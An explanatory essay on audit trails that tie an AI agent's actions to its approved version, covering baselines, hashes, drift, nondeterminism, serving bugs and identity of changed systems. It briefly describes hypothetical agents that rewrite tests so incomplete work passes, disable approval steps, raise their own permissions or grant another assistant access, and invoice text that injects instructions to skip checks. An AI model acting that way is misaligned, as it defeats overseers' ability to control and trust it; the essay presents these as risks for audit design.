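# Audit trails that tie an AI agent's actions to the version that was approved

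## What links an agent's action to its approval?

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it plan, call tools and act with limited human supervision. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code, send email and pay bills. An organisation or regulator approves a particular version of an agent for a particular purpose, but the agent keeps changing afterwards as the supplier updates the model, a colleague rewrites the instructions and the memory fills up. An audit trail is a time-ordered record that lets someone who wasn't there reconstruct what the agent did, which version did it and under whose authority.

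Suppose an AI agent in a company's accounts department paid an invoice yesterday. The bank statement shows the amount and the recipient, but not which version of the agent made the payment or who approved that version for paying invoices. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a similar hypothetical case, in which a bank's chat assistant steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage and the complaint arrives months after the assistant's release. To investigate, the bank has to know which version was serving customers at the time, which prompt templates and settings it used, and who had approved it. In many organisations, those facts are scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

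### The parts of an agent

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as the underlying model plus whatever gives it basic functions, such as memory. Engineers increasingly use the word harness for everything around the model, meaning the software that supplies instructions, memory and tools, carries out tool calls and usually writes the log. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) argues that the model and harness act as a unit, and the test results it collects support this. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 21.5% of the hard tasks on a benchmark about reproducing research when it ran in a harness built for those tasks, and 6.7% in a general-purpose one. On safety, OpenAI reported in 2026 that its models' tendency to compromise systems outside the scope of a test could fall more than a hundredfold under a production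 harness and instructions, compared with its research set-up. That is a developer's preliminary figure from one evaluation, so the size of the effect may differ in other settings. Still, an approval that names only the model omits much of what determines the agent's behaviour.

The model is often the part of an agent that the approving organisation controls least. The provider is the organisation that develops or markets an AI system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. A deployer that rents a model over the internet sees only the name it sends requests to. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested four such models in September 2025 by having each act as a venture investor and read pitches from founders who differed only in name and university. A year later, the providers had retired two of the models and withdrawn a third from the access route used in the test. The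 fourth was still available under the same name, but its preference for founders from elite universities was only about four fifths as large as before.

Facchini's result is a case of drift, a shift in an agent's or model's behaviour away from what testers observed at approval. A provider can cause what Facchini calls version drift by serving the same model differently, for example with new safety filters. It can cause product drift by putting another model behind the same name or withdrawing the model. Some names are meant to cover successive versions. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) describes how DeepSeek has kept the name deepseek-chat available since May 2024 while moving it through several versions of the underlying model. A log entry with that name identifies the product line but not the particular model.

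Instructions, usually called the system prompt, are the standing text that the harness gives the model, and they can be changed without retraining. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began producing theories about "white genocide" in South Africa. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), Grok's maker, xAI, blamed an unauthorised modification that bypassed its review process for prompt changes.

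Authorised changes can alter an agent just as much. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes to the company's programming agent in 2026. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning. On 26 March, it shipped a bug that made the agent lose its earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour. On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which lowered performance by 3% in one later evaluation. Users complained that the agent had become forgetful and less intelligent. The service that delivers the models to outside developers was unaffected, so a log that recorded only the model's name could have looked the same before and after each change.

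Ordinary use changes an agent's memory, which is whatever the harness keeps from one turn or session to the next, without any new release. Two departments that install the same approved agent on Monday have two rather different agents by Friday. Chan and colleagues describe agent instances, each with its own user, interaction history, tools and memory, and one such instance paid the invoice.

Tools are the programs and services that the agent can call, such as the company's payment system. Outsiders maintain many of these tools and can change them. Security researchers call it a rug-pull attack when a tool changes after someone has vetted it but is still trusted.

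Permissions determine which calls the agent may make on its own, which need a person's consent and which it may never make. They are easy to confuse with instructions, which the model may fail to follow. For example, a model whose prompt forbids payments above €10,000 may still attempt one, but a rule in the payment system against such payments would reject it whatever the model writes.

Some agents can now edit parts of their own harness, so their configuration may change during a task. Gertler and colleagues imagine an agent that rewrites a test so that incomplete work passes, then gives a new tool write access, then turns off the approval step for that tool. None of these edits would necessarily look alarming on its own. A recorded configuration may therefore be out of date within an hour.

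### The authorising baseline

Nobody can tell that a part has changed without a fixed description to compare it with. The authorising baseline is that description, the record of what exactly somebody approved. It holds:

- the components and their versions: the model's dated identifier, the harness release, the text of the instructions, the tool definitions, the permission rules and any memory the agent starts with;
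- the purpose, for instance paying invoices from suppliers already on the company's books;
- the limits, such as a ceiling on each payment;
- the test evidence, including which configuration the testers used;
- the conditions, such as an expiry date, exceptions that the approver allowed, and a list of parts that may change without a fresh approval;
- the approver and the date.

The baseline needs to list which parts of the agent may change. An agent with a working memory will differ from its baseline after its first day, so every such agent would be in breach if the baseline made no allowance for memory. Gertler and colleagues propose a harness record that must include this list and who may authorise each change.

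The approver must be a person or body that can be held responsible for the decision, because the agent cannot be. Chan and colleagues note that AI agents are not legal entities. They compare the remedy to licence plates, which let the authorities trace a car to a driver without publishing the driver's name.

Cryptographic hashes and digital signatures make it practical to compare a running agent with the approved baseline. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one comma gives a different one. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given record. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the keyholder signed the record and that nobody has altered it since. The company can therefore store a hash of the approved instructions, have the approver sign the baseline,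 and compare hashes whenever the agent runs. It can hash only files it has, so if it rents its model, it must trust the provider's identifier for that model.

### From the payment back to the tests

With a baseline in place, an auditor can start from the payment and work backwards.

1. **Action to run.** The auditor takes the payment from the bank's records and looks for the matching action record, the trail's entry for that one act. The entry has to point to a run, meaning one episode of work by one instance of the agent.
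2. **Run to configuration.** The auditor then establishes which model, instructions, tools and permissions were in force at the minute of the payment. Gertler and colleagues would have the harness record its configuration when a run begins, every change during the run, and its state at the end.
3. **Configuration to approval.** The auditor compares that configuration with the baseline, and checks that the approval came before the payment and covered this purpose and this amount. Ojewale and colleagues want approvals to sit in the same trail as the technical events, each with its owner, reasons, scope and constraints, so that the order of events is plain. Whether a difference is big enough to void the approval is a separate judgement.
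4. **Approval to test evidence.** Finally the auditor opens the test reports on which the approver relied and checks that the testers ran the configuration that the approver signed for.

The first step is to attribute the action to the agent, and a shared account can prevent this. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) notes that when an agent acts with an employee's credentials, every later log attributes the action to the employee. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives an invented teaching case with the same problem. A mail gateway shows four emails from an agent's account, but the agent's log contains three, and the surviving records don't show whether the agent or a person sent the extra one.

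The step from approval to test evidence fails for a different reason, and the deployer can do less about it. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. Seven published quantitative safety results, and all nine offered dated or otherwise versioned model names. None published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model answering a request is the one described in the safety documents. A deployer can test its own configuration, and probably should anyway, but those results also describe the rented model only until the provider changes it.

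An auditor also has to distinguish approval of the agent's version from approval of the individual payment. The payment approval may be a grant, a recorded permission that a system outside the agent issues for specified actions. A person may have properly authorised a payment made by an agent running on unapproved instructions, or an approved agent may pay without a valid grant. Oswal and Cadeddu, who work for a company that builds control software for agents, point out that controls on identity, authorisation and recording can all work perfectly even after someone has replaced a component of the agent with a compromised one. They say the part of their system meant to detect this does not yet run in the product.

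### Logs, dashboards and model cards

Companies that run agents usually have logs of some kind, but these may not be enough for an audit trail. Debugging logs record what helps developers find faults. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that records a call to a database but neither the query nor the data that came back, so nobody can reconstruct the action. Tools that track model development keep far more technical detail, but Ojewale and colleagues find that they often omit who approved a change and why.

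Who keeps the log also matters. Oswal and Cadeddu consider a record that one party writes, stores and displays about its own conduct adequate for debugging but not for a dispute. That goes a little far, since companies also write their own account books. But financial auditors check those books against outside sources, such as confirmations from third parties, and Zhao and colleagues note that by default there is no such source to check an agent's log against.

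Live monitoring lets a person or program step in while an agent is working. It can stop a bad payment, which an audit trail cannot, but it does not by itself record why the agent made the payments that went through or who had allowed them. The two can share components. Some of the *Auditable Agents* researchers built a checkpoint that inspects each tool call before it takes effect and writes a signed record of the call and the decision. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, which is negligible next to the seconds a model takes to respond.

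A model card is a developer's summary of a model's abilities, tests and limits at release. It can serve as evidence in the baseline, but it describes only the model at that date, whereas the invoice agent was a model running inside a harness at a later date. Draft guidance on AI documentation from NIST, the US standards agency, has the same gap because it covers datasets and models but leaves whole systems to future work. It therefore has no defined place for approval steps or spending rules.

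### Accountability, auditability and auditing

Nian and colleagues distinguish accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is the goal, and an organisation achieves it when an auditor can tell whether the agent followed the rules and who is responsible for any breach. A system is auditable when it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to make accountability possible. Auditing means reconstructing what happened, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility.

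More auditing cannot make up for information missing from the records, which is a flaw in the system's auditability. Suppose that company policy lets only approved versions pay invoices, but the action records have no field for the version. Even excellent auditors with every log the company owns could not determine from those logs whether yesterday's payment complied. Nian and colleagues prove that if no relevant entry contains a field that a rule depends on, compliance with the rule is undecidable, however many events the log holds.

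Their concept of accountability is less demanding than the one Facchini takes from the political scientist Mark Bovens. For Bovens, accountability is a relationship in which an actor must explain its conduct to a forum, and the forum can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. By that definition, even a flawless audit trail would produce no accountability if nobody with those powers read it. Facchini adds that this relationship assumes that whoever gives the explanation also controls the system. A deployer that rents a model has to explain changes that it did not make and may not have noticed.

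Regulators and boards are both forums in this sense. A regulator needs the trail to check whether the evidence it accepted still describes the system in use, and whether the provider or the deployer made a change that matters. A board needs it to check whether the company is running what the board authorised, within the limits the board set, and to see who accepted the remaining risk.

Either may want an outside opinion. The established way to get one is an assurance engagement, in which an independent practitioner tests a statement against agreed criteria and reports a conclusion. Before accepting the work, the practitioner checks whether the criteria are suitable and the necessary evidence is available. Zhao and colleagues apply this method to the claim "The deployed agent is the one we documented." Testing that claim requires records of each run that identify the version of the model,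 the tool definitions and every control, such as an approval step. Those versions must match the ones in force. Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, from December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists and from August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The article does not specify which records are needed to test such a claim, so the organisation has to choose them before the agent makes its first payment.

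## Why is auditing a learning system different from auditing ordinary software?

If a program passed its tests in January and nobody has changed it since, auditors of ordinary software assume it still works in June. Much of the paperwork around business software exists to show that nobody has changed it. An AI agent needs the same paperwork, but it may behave differently in June even if none of its files have changed.

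### How auditors check an ordinary program

Suppose the accounts department used a conventional payment program instead of an agent, and it rejected any invoice above €10,000 that a manager hadn't signed off. NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, SP 800-53, covers how a company should keep track of such a program.

The company first writes a configuration baseline, a formally reviewed specification of the system's components and settings. Anyone who wants to change the program must then propose the change, usually in a change ticket, a numbered request that records the change and who approved it. Someone analyses the likely effects, developers test the change in a separate environment, and a change board accepts or rejects it. The tests normally include regression tests, which repeat old tests to check that the new code hasn't broken anything. For selected components, the catalogue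 also offers a two-person rule, which requires two qualified people to approve any change before it goes in. This is one form of separation of duties, the principle that nobody should be able to write, approve and install a change alone.

The company also has to check that the running program is the one the board accepted. It can do this by comparing hashes of the installed files with those of the approved release at every start-up. The system keeps a log, and NIST says each entry should establish the type of event, its time, place, source and outcome, and who or what was involved.

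Financial auditors test much the same things under the name of general IT controls. According to ICAEW, a British accountancy body, the processes they look at are access to the IT environment, changes to programs, and IT operations. For operations, AUASB's *Identifying and Assessing the Risks of Material Misstatement* (2021), the Australian version of the international standard, gives examples such as checking that scheduled jobs ran successfully and that backups took place.

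PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard for auditing a company's controls over financial reporting, calls this shortcut benchmarking. An auditor who tested the €10,000 rule last year may conclude, without repeating the tests, that it still works if the general IT controls are effective and the auditor verifies that the rule hasn't changed since.

This reasoning depends on three assumptions:

1. The running files are the approved files.
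2. The same files treat the same input in the same way.
3. The inputs that the testers tried are a good guide to the ones they didn't.

For the payment rule, all three assumptions are pretty safe. The program compares a number with 10,000, so an auditor who has tried €9,999, €10,000 and €10,001 and read the relevant line of code knows what will happen to an invoice for €73,412. For an agent, matching hashes support only the first assumption, and only for the files the company holds.

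### Same model, same question, different answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the serving software picks one, usually with some randomness. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same question should get the same answer.

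Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes a test in which researchers gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

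The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0 because the 0.1 is lost in the first addition, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the fastest order of addition depends on the size of the batch, so one user's answer can depend on how busy the server was. Given exactly the same batch, the server produces the same result every time. Thinking Machines found that the unpredictable order in which parallel processors finish, which many engineers had blamed, plays no part when a typical model generates text.

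When the researchers rewrote the relevant operations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers came out identical. The new method was slower, though. In a separate test on a smaller model, an improved version of it took 42 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers, compared with 26 seconds for the standard software. Whoever runs the server can accept the slowdown, but a deployer that rents the model can't make the provider do so.

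*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that changing the number or version of the graphics processors can also change a model's answers. The problem is worst in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. A rounding difference in an early token can change the reasoning that follows and affect the model's accuracy.

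An auditor therefore can't give the agent yesterday's invoice again and expect the same output. If the agent now declines to pay, that doesn't prove anyone tampered with it. Most differences in output are probably harmless, but an agent works from its own earlier text over many steps, so a small difference in wording near the start could lead to a different payment.

### The September 2025 faults at Anthropic

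Faults in the serving software can have much larger effects than rounding. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that degraded its Claude models' answers in August and September 2025. The models kept their names throughout, and the company attributes the problems to infrastructure bugs alone. These bugs also affected the service for outside developers, unlike the 2026 changes to Claude Code, the company's programming agent.

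The first bug began on 5 August, when Anthropic's systems started sending about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for an upcoming version of the service that could take in much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the problem worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. A user who had reached a wrong server once was likely to return to it with the next message. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted.

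The second bug was a configuration error made on 25 August on one type of chip. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, and a few people who asked a question in English may have seen Thai characters in the middle of the answer. The third came from a rewrite of the code that picks the next token. Engineers had removed a December 2024 workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem, but the workaround had also been hiding a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. Without the workaround, the code could fail to consider the most probable token. The same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next, and the bug's behaviour changed with unrelated details such as whether a debugging tool was switched on.

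Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not easily tell their reports from the usual variation in feedback and only opened an investigation late in the month. It deployed a fix for the routing bug on 4 September, 30 days after the bug appeared. The company's benchmarks, safety evaluations and small-group trials of changes had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The three bugs also produced different symptoms on different platforms, which looked like random noise, and when complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change.

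A customer's own tests could also easily have missed the first bug. If each of 100 test requests in early August had an independent 0.8% chance of reaching a wrong server, the chance that none did was 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 45%. The customer's instructions and harness would still have matched their approved hashes, and the model name in the log would have been correct.

### What a hosted model hides

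A deployer that rents a model can't hash its weights (the learned numbers that determine how it responds) or see which chips, compiler or routing rules the provider used for a given request. Even after a provider admits to a fault, the deployer may not know which of its requests were affected. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) quotes Anthropic's notice to customers that a problem with Sonnet 4 had affected "a small percentage" of requests between 5 August and 4 September. A company whose agent paid 2,000 invoices in that month couldn't tell from the notice which of them had gone through a faulty server.

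The usual advice is to pin the version, which means requesting a dated release by its exact identifier instead of a general name such as deepseek-chat. Pinning is worth doing because it guards against a planned switch to a newer model and lets the deployer name a particular release in the action record. But the deployer still has to trust the identifier, and can use the release only until the provider retires it. Pinning also covers only the model, so a customer who had pinned Sonnet 4 to a dated release would still have been exposed to the routing bug.

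The rate of misrouting also varied with the cloud service used to reach the model. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. These figures are a good reason to record in the audit trail the channel through which an organisation obtained its model, as Ojewale and colleagues propose.

Financial auditors have long dealt with companies that outsource processing, such as payroll, to a supplier. The PCAOB's standard lets auditors rely on a report by the supplier's own auditor if that auditor tested the supplier's controls over a stated period. A report that only describes the controls is not evidence that they work. If the report is old, the company's auditor has to ask what has changed since. A similar report on a model provider would need to cover routing, compilers and the code that picks tokens, because the 2025 faults arose there.

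The standard also suggests testing the customer's own checks on the supplier, such as whether the customer independently recalculates a sample of items. Recalculating works for payroll because each payslip has one right answer. Running the model again only produces another answer of uncertain quality, so the customer would do better to check the agent's payments against purchase orders.

A company can avoid some of these problems by running an openly released model on its own machines, where it can hash the weights, freeze the serving software and accept slower processing in exchange for repeatable arithmetic. These steps make the second assumption, that the same files process the same input in the same way, much more reliable, but they do little to support the third.

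### Inputs that nobody tested

An agent's next action depends on all of the model's input at that moment, including its instructions, its memory, the invoice it is handling and any documents it has looked up. Even if the approved files are identical in March and June, a note the agent saved in April that a certain supplier's bills are always urgent can change which invoices it pays first.

Ordinary programs also read data, but their developers can keep data apart from commands. In one of NIST's examples, a field that accepts numbers from 1 to 100 rejects "387" and "abc". The catalogue also recommends interfaces that separate data from code, so that text typed into a field can't change the command the program runs. A language model has no equivalent barrier, because it receives the company's instructions and the supplier's invoice as one stream of text. Developers train models to prioritize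 the company's instructions, but the training isn't completely reliable, so an agent may sometimes obey a sentence in an invoice that tells it to skip the purchase-order check.

Since anyone can write anything in an invoice, testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. If the agent handles 1,000 test invoices correctly, they can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.3%, because an agent with that failure rate would have only a 5% chance of making no mistakes in the test. At 10,000 invoices a month, a rate just under that limit would still mean almost 30 mistakes. The estimate also applies only to invoices like the ones tested, and the agent may do much worse on handwritten or Portuguese invoices if the test included none.

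Testers try only a few of the inputs that an ordinary payment program or a learned model could receive. A reviewer can read the program's code to find out how it handles the rest, but nobody can yet read a model's weights to find its rule for, say, duplicate invoices.

Hashes can also raise false alarms. Correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions changes the hash, although the agent may behave exactly as before. A company that suspended its agent after every mismatch would get little use out of it, especially if the hash covered the agent's memory. But the company can't judge an edit's effect by its size either, as Anthropic found with its instruction to keep answers short. Even repairing the compiler problem in 2025 changed the models' behaviour a little. Anthropic warned that the new method might include slightly different tokens, and that in rare cases users might want to adjust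 their settings.

### Doesn't ordinary software depend on its surroundings too?

Ordinary software can also go wrong without a change to its code, and the PCAOB's standard accounts for this. A program that calculates interest can go wrong because of an error in its table of rates, and a control designed for positive amounts stops working once credits appear in the file. Under the standard, auditors should therefore repeat the full test after a while, even if the program hasn't changed.

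Security controls can become outdated in the same way. Dhivya Balasubramanian, writing for ISACA, an association of IT auditors, gives the example of a 2022 break-in at Uber. An attacker with a contractor's stolen credentials sent login requests to the contractor until the contractor gave in and approved one. The control worked as designed, but its designers had assumed that people would approve only their own logins. And all three of Anthropic's bugs were in ordinary software.

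So several of the differences are differences of degree. Engineers can remove the rounding problem, though the system then runs somewhat more slowly. Companies outsourced their data processing long before they rented models, and an agent's memory resembles a table of rates that changes every day.

Two other differences seem to be of kind rather than degree. The first is that nobody wrote the rules by which a model handles an unfamiliar invoice, so a reviewer has nothing to read for cases the tests don't cover. Older statistical models, such as credit scores, share this problem to some extent, but they usually take a fixed set of fields and return a number. The second is that the agent has no barrier between data and instructions, so anyone who can send it a document may be able to influence what it does next.

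Under the PCAOB's standard, an auditor deciding whether benchmarking is suitable should ask whether the control corresponds to a defined program, whether the application is stable, and whether there is a reliable record of when the running programs were compiled. The €10,000 limit in the payment program does well on all three. An agent's tendency to refuse duplicate invoices does badly, because no identifiable part of the model is responsible for it, the agent changes often, and a deployer has no reliable compilation record for a rented model. This is a good reason to put the most important limits in ordinary software around the agent, where auditors can still use benchmarking.

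### Which controls carry over

Most traditional change controls apply to agents unchanged, because an agent's instructions, tool definitions and permission rules are ordinary files. The company can require a ticket and two approvers for each edit, check the files' hashes at start-up and keep old versions to restore if needed. Ojewale and colleagues would treat retrieval indexes, the searchable collections of documents that some agents consult, the same way. FedRAMP's *Configuration Management*, guidance from the US government's programme for approving cloud services, allows hashes where digital signatures are unavailable. NIST's catalogue also includes an automatic block on any change that lacks the necessary approval, which is aimed at the kind of bypass xAI blamed for Grok's outburst.

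An agent's log needs to include more than a log for ordinary software. NIST's standard log contents don't include the model version or the documents the agent had read, although its catalogue lets organisations add their own fields.

Separation of duties has to cover the agent as well as the staff. Nirupam Samanta, also writing for ISACA, imagines an agent that raises its own permissions for 30 minutes to finish a task. The auditor later finds a log entry for the change, but no ticket and no human approval. In another hypothetical case from Samanta, an agent gives a second AI assistant access to a company's knowledge system because the assistant's task seems to require it. The old rule that nobody may approve their own request would cover the first case, and the second needs an approver outside the agent.

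Regression testing has to change the most. Testers have to run each case many times, report how often the agent fails, and repeat the tests on a schedule even when none of the company's files has changed. A lack of complaints about an agent is no substitute for these tests, just as, under the PCAOB's standard, auditors should not infer that a control works merely because they found no errors in the accounts.

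The table compares the audit of the payment program with that of an agent that uses a rented model.

| | Ordinary payment program | AI agent on a rented model |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Code, settings and reference tables | Also the model release, access route, instructions, tools and starting memory |
| Matching hashes | The running program is the approved one | The company's own files are the approved ones; the model and its servers remain unchecked |
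| Same input again | Normally the same result | Possibly a different result, even at temperature zero |
| Passed tests | Together with readable code, a good guide to untested inputs | An estimated failure rate for similar inputs |
| Text from outsiders | Developers can stop it from acting as a command | It may influence the agent as an instruction would |
| No recorded change | Earlier tests can stand for a while | Testers need to repeat the tests on a schedule |
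| Tickets, access limits and two-person approval | Apply to staff | Apply to staff and to changes that the agent makes |

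## When is a changed agent still the one that was approved?

An AI agent will differ from its approved baseline on almost any day, if only in its memory. An auditor has to decide whether the difference is a material change, meaning one large enough that the earlier approval, or the evidence behind it, no longer covers the agent.

Whether a changed agent is still the approved one depends on what has to stay the same. That could be the agent's components, its function, its behaviour within some tolerance, or its fit with the terms of the approval. These four tests often give different results, and each is wrong in some cases.

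The answer also depends on who is asking. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) starts from a user whose personal agent moves from a laptop to a server, gets a new model and finishes an old task in a different harness. The user still thinks of it as the same agent, which is correct under the paper's definition of an agent by its identity, memory and code. An approver, however, needs to know whether the test results still apply. Those results came from a particular model in a particular harness, and keeping the same memory isn't enough to make them apply to a new combination.

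### The same components

The simplest test is whether all the agent's parts are identical to the approved ones. A program can check this by comparing hashes, and nobody can argue that a change was too small to count. This test works well if a company runs an open model on its own machines and freezes everything, including the agent's memory.

Few companies want an agent that can't remember anything, though, and a hash that covers the memory changes whenever the memory does. The obvious remedy is to leave the memory out of the hash. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) propose this in *Episodic-to-Semantic Consolidation Without Identity Drift* for robots that work under a certificate in hospitals, factories and warehouses. The certificate covers a fixed description of the robot, and whatever the robot learns goes into a separate database that the hash ignores. In their example, a robot fails to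 grasp glass cups three times with a force of 15 newtons and succeeds twelve times with 25. The database then stores 25 newtons as the recommended force for glass cups, and the robot's planning software reads it before the next attempt.

The design uses fixed rules to produce each recommendation from the robot's event log, so a reviewer can trace the recommendation to the attempts behind it. In a simulation with 1,000 decisions, the learned facts cut unproductive attempts by about 80% compared with a statistical baseline, and the hash never changed.

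But that 80% also measures how much the robot's behavior changed while its certificate stayed the same. An invoice agent could learn by the same method that a certain supplier's bills rarely need checking, and its certificate would still match. A match is good evidence only about the parts that the hash covers.

### The same function

People often replace parts of a machine and still consider it the same machine. Similarly, if a provider retires a model and a company's agent uses the successor to pay the same invoices by the same rules, it is natural to say that the company still has its invoice agent. The EU AI Act also gives weight to function. Under the Act, an unplanned change is a "substantial modification" if it affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

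Functions can be described too broadly. A chatbot's function might be to generate text from prompts, which covers both a virtual therapist and a reviewer of scientific papers. Even a narrow description leaves a lot out. An agent that pays every invoice on time but also emails suppliers' bank details to strangers is still performing its function of paying invoices.

The philosopher Andrea Ferrario tries to repair the test by adding standards for how well a system performs its function. The idea builds on work by Massimiliano Carrara and Pieter Vermaas, who argued that the identity of an artefact depends on what it is for and on the norms of the setting in which people use it. Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, extended this account to AI. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, then applied it to the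 EU AI Act. On this account, three things make a system the one it is:

- its techno-function, which is what its designers built it to do;
- its trustworthiness profile, the set of requirements it has to meet in its setting, such as accuracy, fairness and explainability, each with a document stating how far the system will meet it;
- its trustworthiness level, a single score for how well it meets those requirements at a given time.

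A system is the same on two dates if it has the same function, profile and level on both. The same test determines whether two copies running at the same time are the same system. Comparing copies matters for agents because their memories soon diverge. If an auditor finds a fault in one copy, someone has to decide whether the finding applies to the other.

### Ferrario's hospital

Ferrario illustrates the account with an AI system that sorts patients arriving at an emergency department into high and low priority. The system passes its pre-market tests and gets its certificate. Then a respiratory disease that mainly affects older people breaks out, and the patients no longer resemble those in the data the developers used to build the system.

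The provider responds with about a month of overnight updates. It retrains the model on new hospital data, adds fairness constraints to reduce differences between age groups, and adds counterfactual explanations, which tell a family what would have had to be different for the patient to get high priority. Meanwhile, the hospital's engineers make further changes that the provider doesn't supervise. Clinicians later notice that different patients are getting matching explanations, which makes the explanations useless in conversations with families. The provider insists that the system is the same and points out that its accuracy is stable. Many clinicians disagree and want a full reassessment, which would be expensive. The provider has sold the system to twelve healthcare institutions in the country.

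If function were the only test, the provider would be right that this is the same system, because it still sorts patients into two groups. Ferrario sides with the clinicians, arguing that the fairness constraints and new explanations changed the system's profile, so it is no longer the certified system unless the provider had set out these changes in advance. Ferrario also treats the retraining as a likely sign that the system's level had fallen. This argument is weaker because the provider in the story reports stable accuracy and nobody has measured the other requirements.

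The system could lose its certificate even over a measure to protect older patients, because the approver never examined that measure, and a well-meant change can do damage elsewhere, as the explanations showed. However, providers may put off useful repairs if each one means a new assessment. They can reduce this problem by planning changes in advance, although Ferrario concedes that nobody could foresee every acceptable change.

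### Do the levels have to be equal?

Taken literally, Ferrario's criterion is far too strict. If the hospital's system improved from 94.1% accuracy to 94.2%, its score could change, and it would then be a different system. No system that learns or runs on a rented model could count as the same system for long.

Ferrario therefore suggests dividing the scores into a few levels, such as high, medium and low. Small changes in accuracy or safety can leave the system at the same level, but if it moves to another, the provider should consider a new assessment. A brief decline in one requirement can be tolerable if the others stay high, because the level combines them all, as a car's safety rating combines many separate checks.

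Plateaus solve the problem of tiny changes but create two others. A system just above a boundary can lose its status through a trivial decline, while one at the top of the same plateau can get much worse and keep its status. Any threshold has these problems, and a company can live with them. The combined score is more worrying, because a weighted average might not change at all if the triage system became more accurate for most patients but less fair to the oldest. Ferrario leaves the weights to the designer, who must declare and justify them. An approver would be wise to set a separate minimum for each requirement that matters, so that a gain in one can't offset a loss in another.

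### The same behaviour, within a tolerance

A third test is whether the agent still behaves as it did at approval, within an agreed margin, regardless of changes to its parts. This suits deployers of rented models, who can't inspect most of the components. It lets a corrected spelling mistake pass, and it can catch a fault in the provider's servers that leaves every name and hash unchanged.

An experiment in *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) shows why behaviour needs its own check. Tallam gave an agent built on GPT-4.1 mini a short self-description, which is text in its instructions about what kind of assistant it is. The original instructed it to be careful, thorough and open about uncertainty. An edited version instructed it to be concise and decisive and to keep caveats to a minimum. In some conditions, the agent also had a series of conversations in which users praised speed, and it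 chose what to save in its memory. Tallam then gave it five workplace problems, including an odd-looking payment request just below the amount that would trigger a manual check.

The experiment had four conditions. The control had the original description and no memories. The second had only the edited description, and the third had the edited description plus memories. In the fourth, Tallam restored the original description but left the memories in place. Another model, GPT-4.1, scored the answers from 1 to 7.

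| Condition | Bias towards action | Thoroughness | Awareness of uncertainty | Resemblance to the edited style | Match with current description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 3.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description | 6.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description and memories | 6.4 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Original description restored, memories kept | 5.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.6 |

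Restoring the description only partly reversed the change in behaviour. Resemblance to the edited style had risen from 2.0 to 7.0, then fell to 5.4, so about two thirds of the shift remained ((5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68). An auditor who checked only the instructions would have found the approved text and missed the remaining change.

The experiment is small, with one model family, five tasks and a language model as judge. Its design also doesn't establish the cause. The saved conversations included direct requests, such as asking the agent to remember that speed mattered more to the team than completeness. Memories like that would probably make any assistant brisker, whatever description it had when it saved them. No condition gave the agent the same conversations under its original description, or both restored that description and cleared the memory.

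Tallam also ran a pilot with GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, using 50 neutral technical questions and answers as the memory. After restoration, the models' answers were still roughly 80% as far from the control's as before, on a measure of meaning. But the edited description alone, without any memories, had moved the answers about as far. The pilot also didn't measure how much two ordinary answers from the control would differ. Tallam accepts that the pilot can't separate the effect of memory from a general sensitivity to context. Together, the two tests are good evidence that restoring one file is not a full rollback, but only weak evidence about the cause.

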